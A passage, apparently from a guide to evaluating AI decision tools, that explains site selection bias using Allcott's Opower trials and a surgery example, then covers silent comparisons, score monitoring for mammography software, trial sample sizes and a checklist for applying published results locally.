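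### Places that volunteer first are not typical

*Site selection bias* arises when the places that take part in trials would benefit more, or less, than the places that don't. Allcott (2015) could measure this bias in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* because the company Opower tested nearly the same programme in 111 randomized trials. Opower mailed American households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'.

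In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used data on 508,000 households in those trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting in two ways for differences such as house size and electric heating. The predictions were about 1.7% and 1.9%, but the true average was 1.26%. The higher prediction was less accurate than the unadjusted result. The adjustment raised it because homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials and were more common at the later sites.

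Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Data on individual households did not fully capture these differences between places.

In a similar case from medicine, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. The operation became nearly twice as common after the trials found it effective, but Allcott cites evidence that death rates were higher at hospitals that were not in the trials.

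A hospital that volunteers for an AI trial may have unusually keen radiologists, so its result would overstate the benefit at other hospitals. A benefits office that volunteers to test human review may already have fixed its algorithm's worst mistakes, leaving reviewers little to catch, so its result would understate how much review helps elsewhere. Running more trials at volunteer sites doesn't remove this bias, but choosing sites at random would.

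For Opower's programme, trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-experimental comparisons at the site itself did, so the fact that a trial was run elsewhere isn't a reason to prefer a site's own unrandomized data.

### Silent comparisons and local trials

In a silent comparison, a site runs the software on its own cases without anyone seeing the output. This shows how many cases the software would flag and, if the cases are also checked independently, how often it is wrong.

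A clinic can detect a problem quickly from the scores alone. Transpara's developers aim to put about 10% of examinations in each band from 1 to 10, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. With 10,000 examinations, a clinic could estimate the share scoring 10 to within 0.6 percentage points, so a shift as large as the Swiss one would be obvious. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes such a check on 36,581 records from four American centres, comparing each centre's scores with a reference distribution.

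Normal-looking scores don't prove that the software is accurate. Those 10,000 examinations would include only about 50 cancers, too few to measure accuracy well. If 87% of cancers normally score 10, the margin of error on that share would be about 9 percentage points.

Measuring how reviewers respond to the output still takes a trial. At the site where half the cases are simple and half are complex, review should reduce errors from 35 to 28 per 1,000 cases. A trial would need about 9,800 cases in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

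### A checklist

1. Write down who and what handles a case now, and who and what would handle it afterwards. If the published trial compared different pathways, look for another trial or run one.
2. Compare the software version, threshold and equipment with the trial's. If any of them differ, run a silent comparison before using the software on real cases.
3. Sort recent cases into the trial's types and reweight its effects. If a common type was missing from the trial, don't extend the result to it.
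4. Compare reviewers' experience, minutes per case and override rates with the trial's. If they differ a lot, run a local trial or change the staffing to match.
5. Find out how the trial chose its sites. If they were a few enthusiastic volunteers, expect a different effect, and run a local trial if a smaller benefit would change the decision.
6. List the shocks that the trial didn't cover, such as a recession or a new benefit rule, and decide who would take over if the algorithm failed.
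7. If a local trial is necessary but would be too small, run it jointly with similar sites.
8. If the published result passes all these checks, rely on it, but keep a random share of cases on the old pathway where this is safe, and repeat the silent comparison before each software update.
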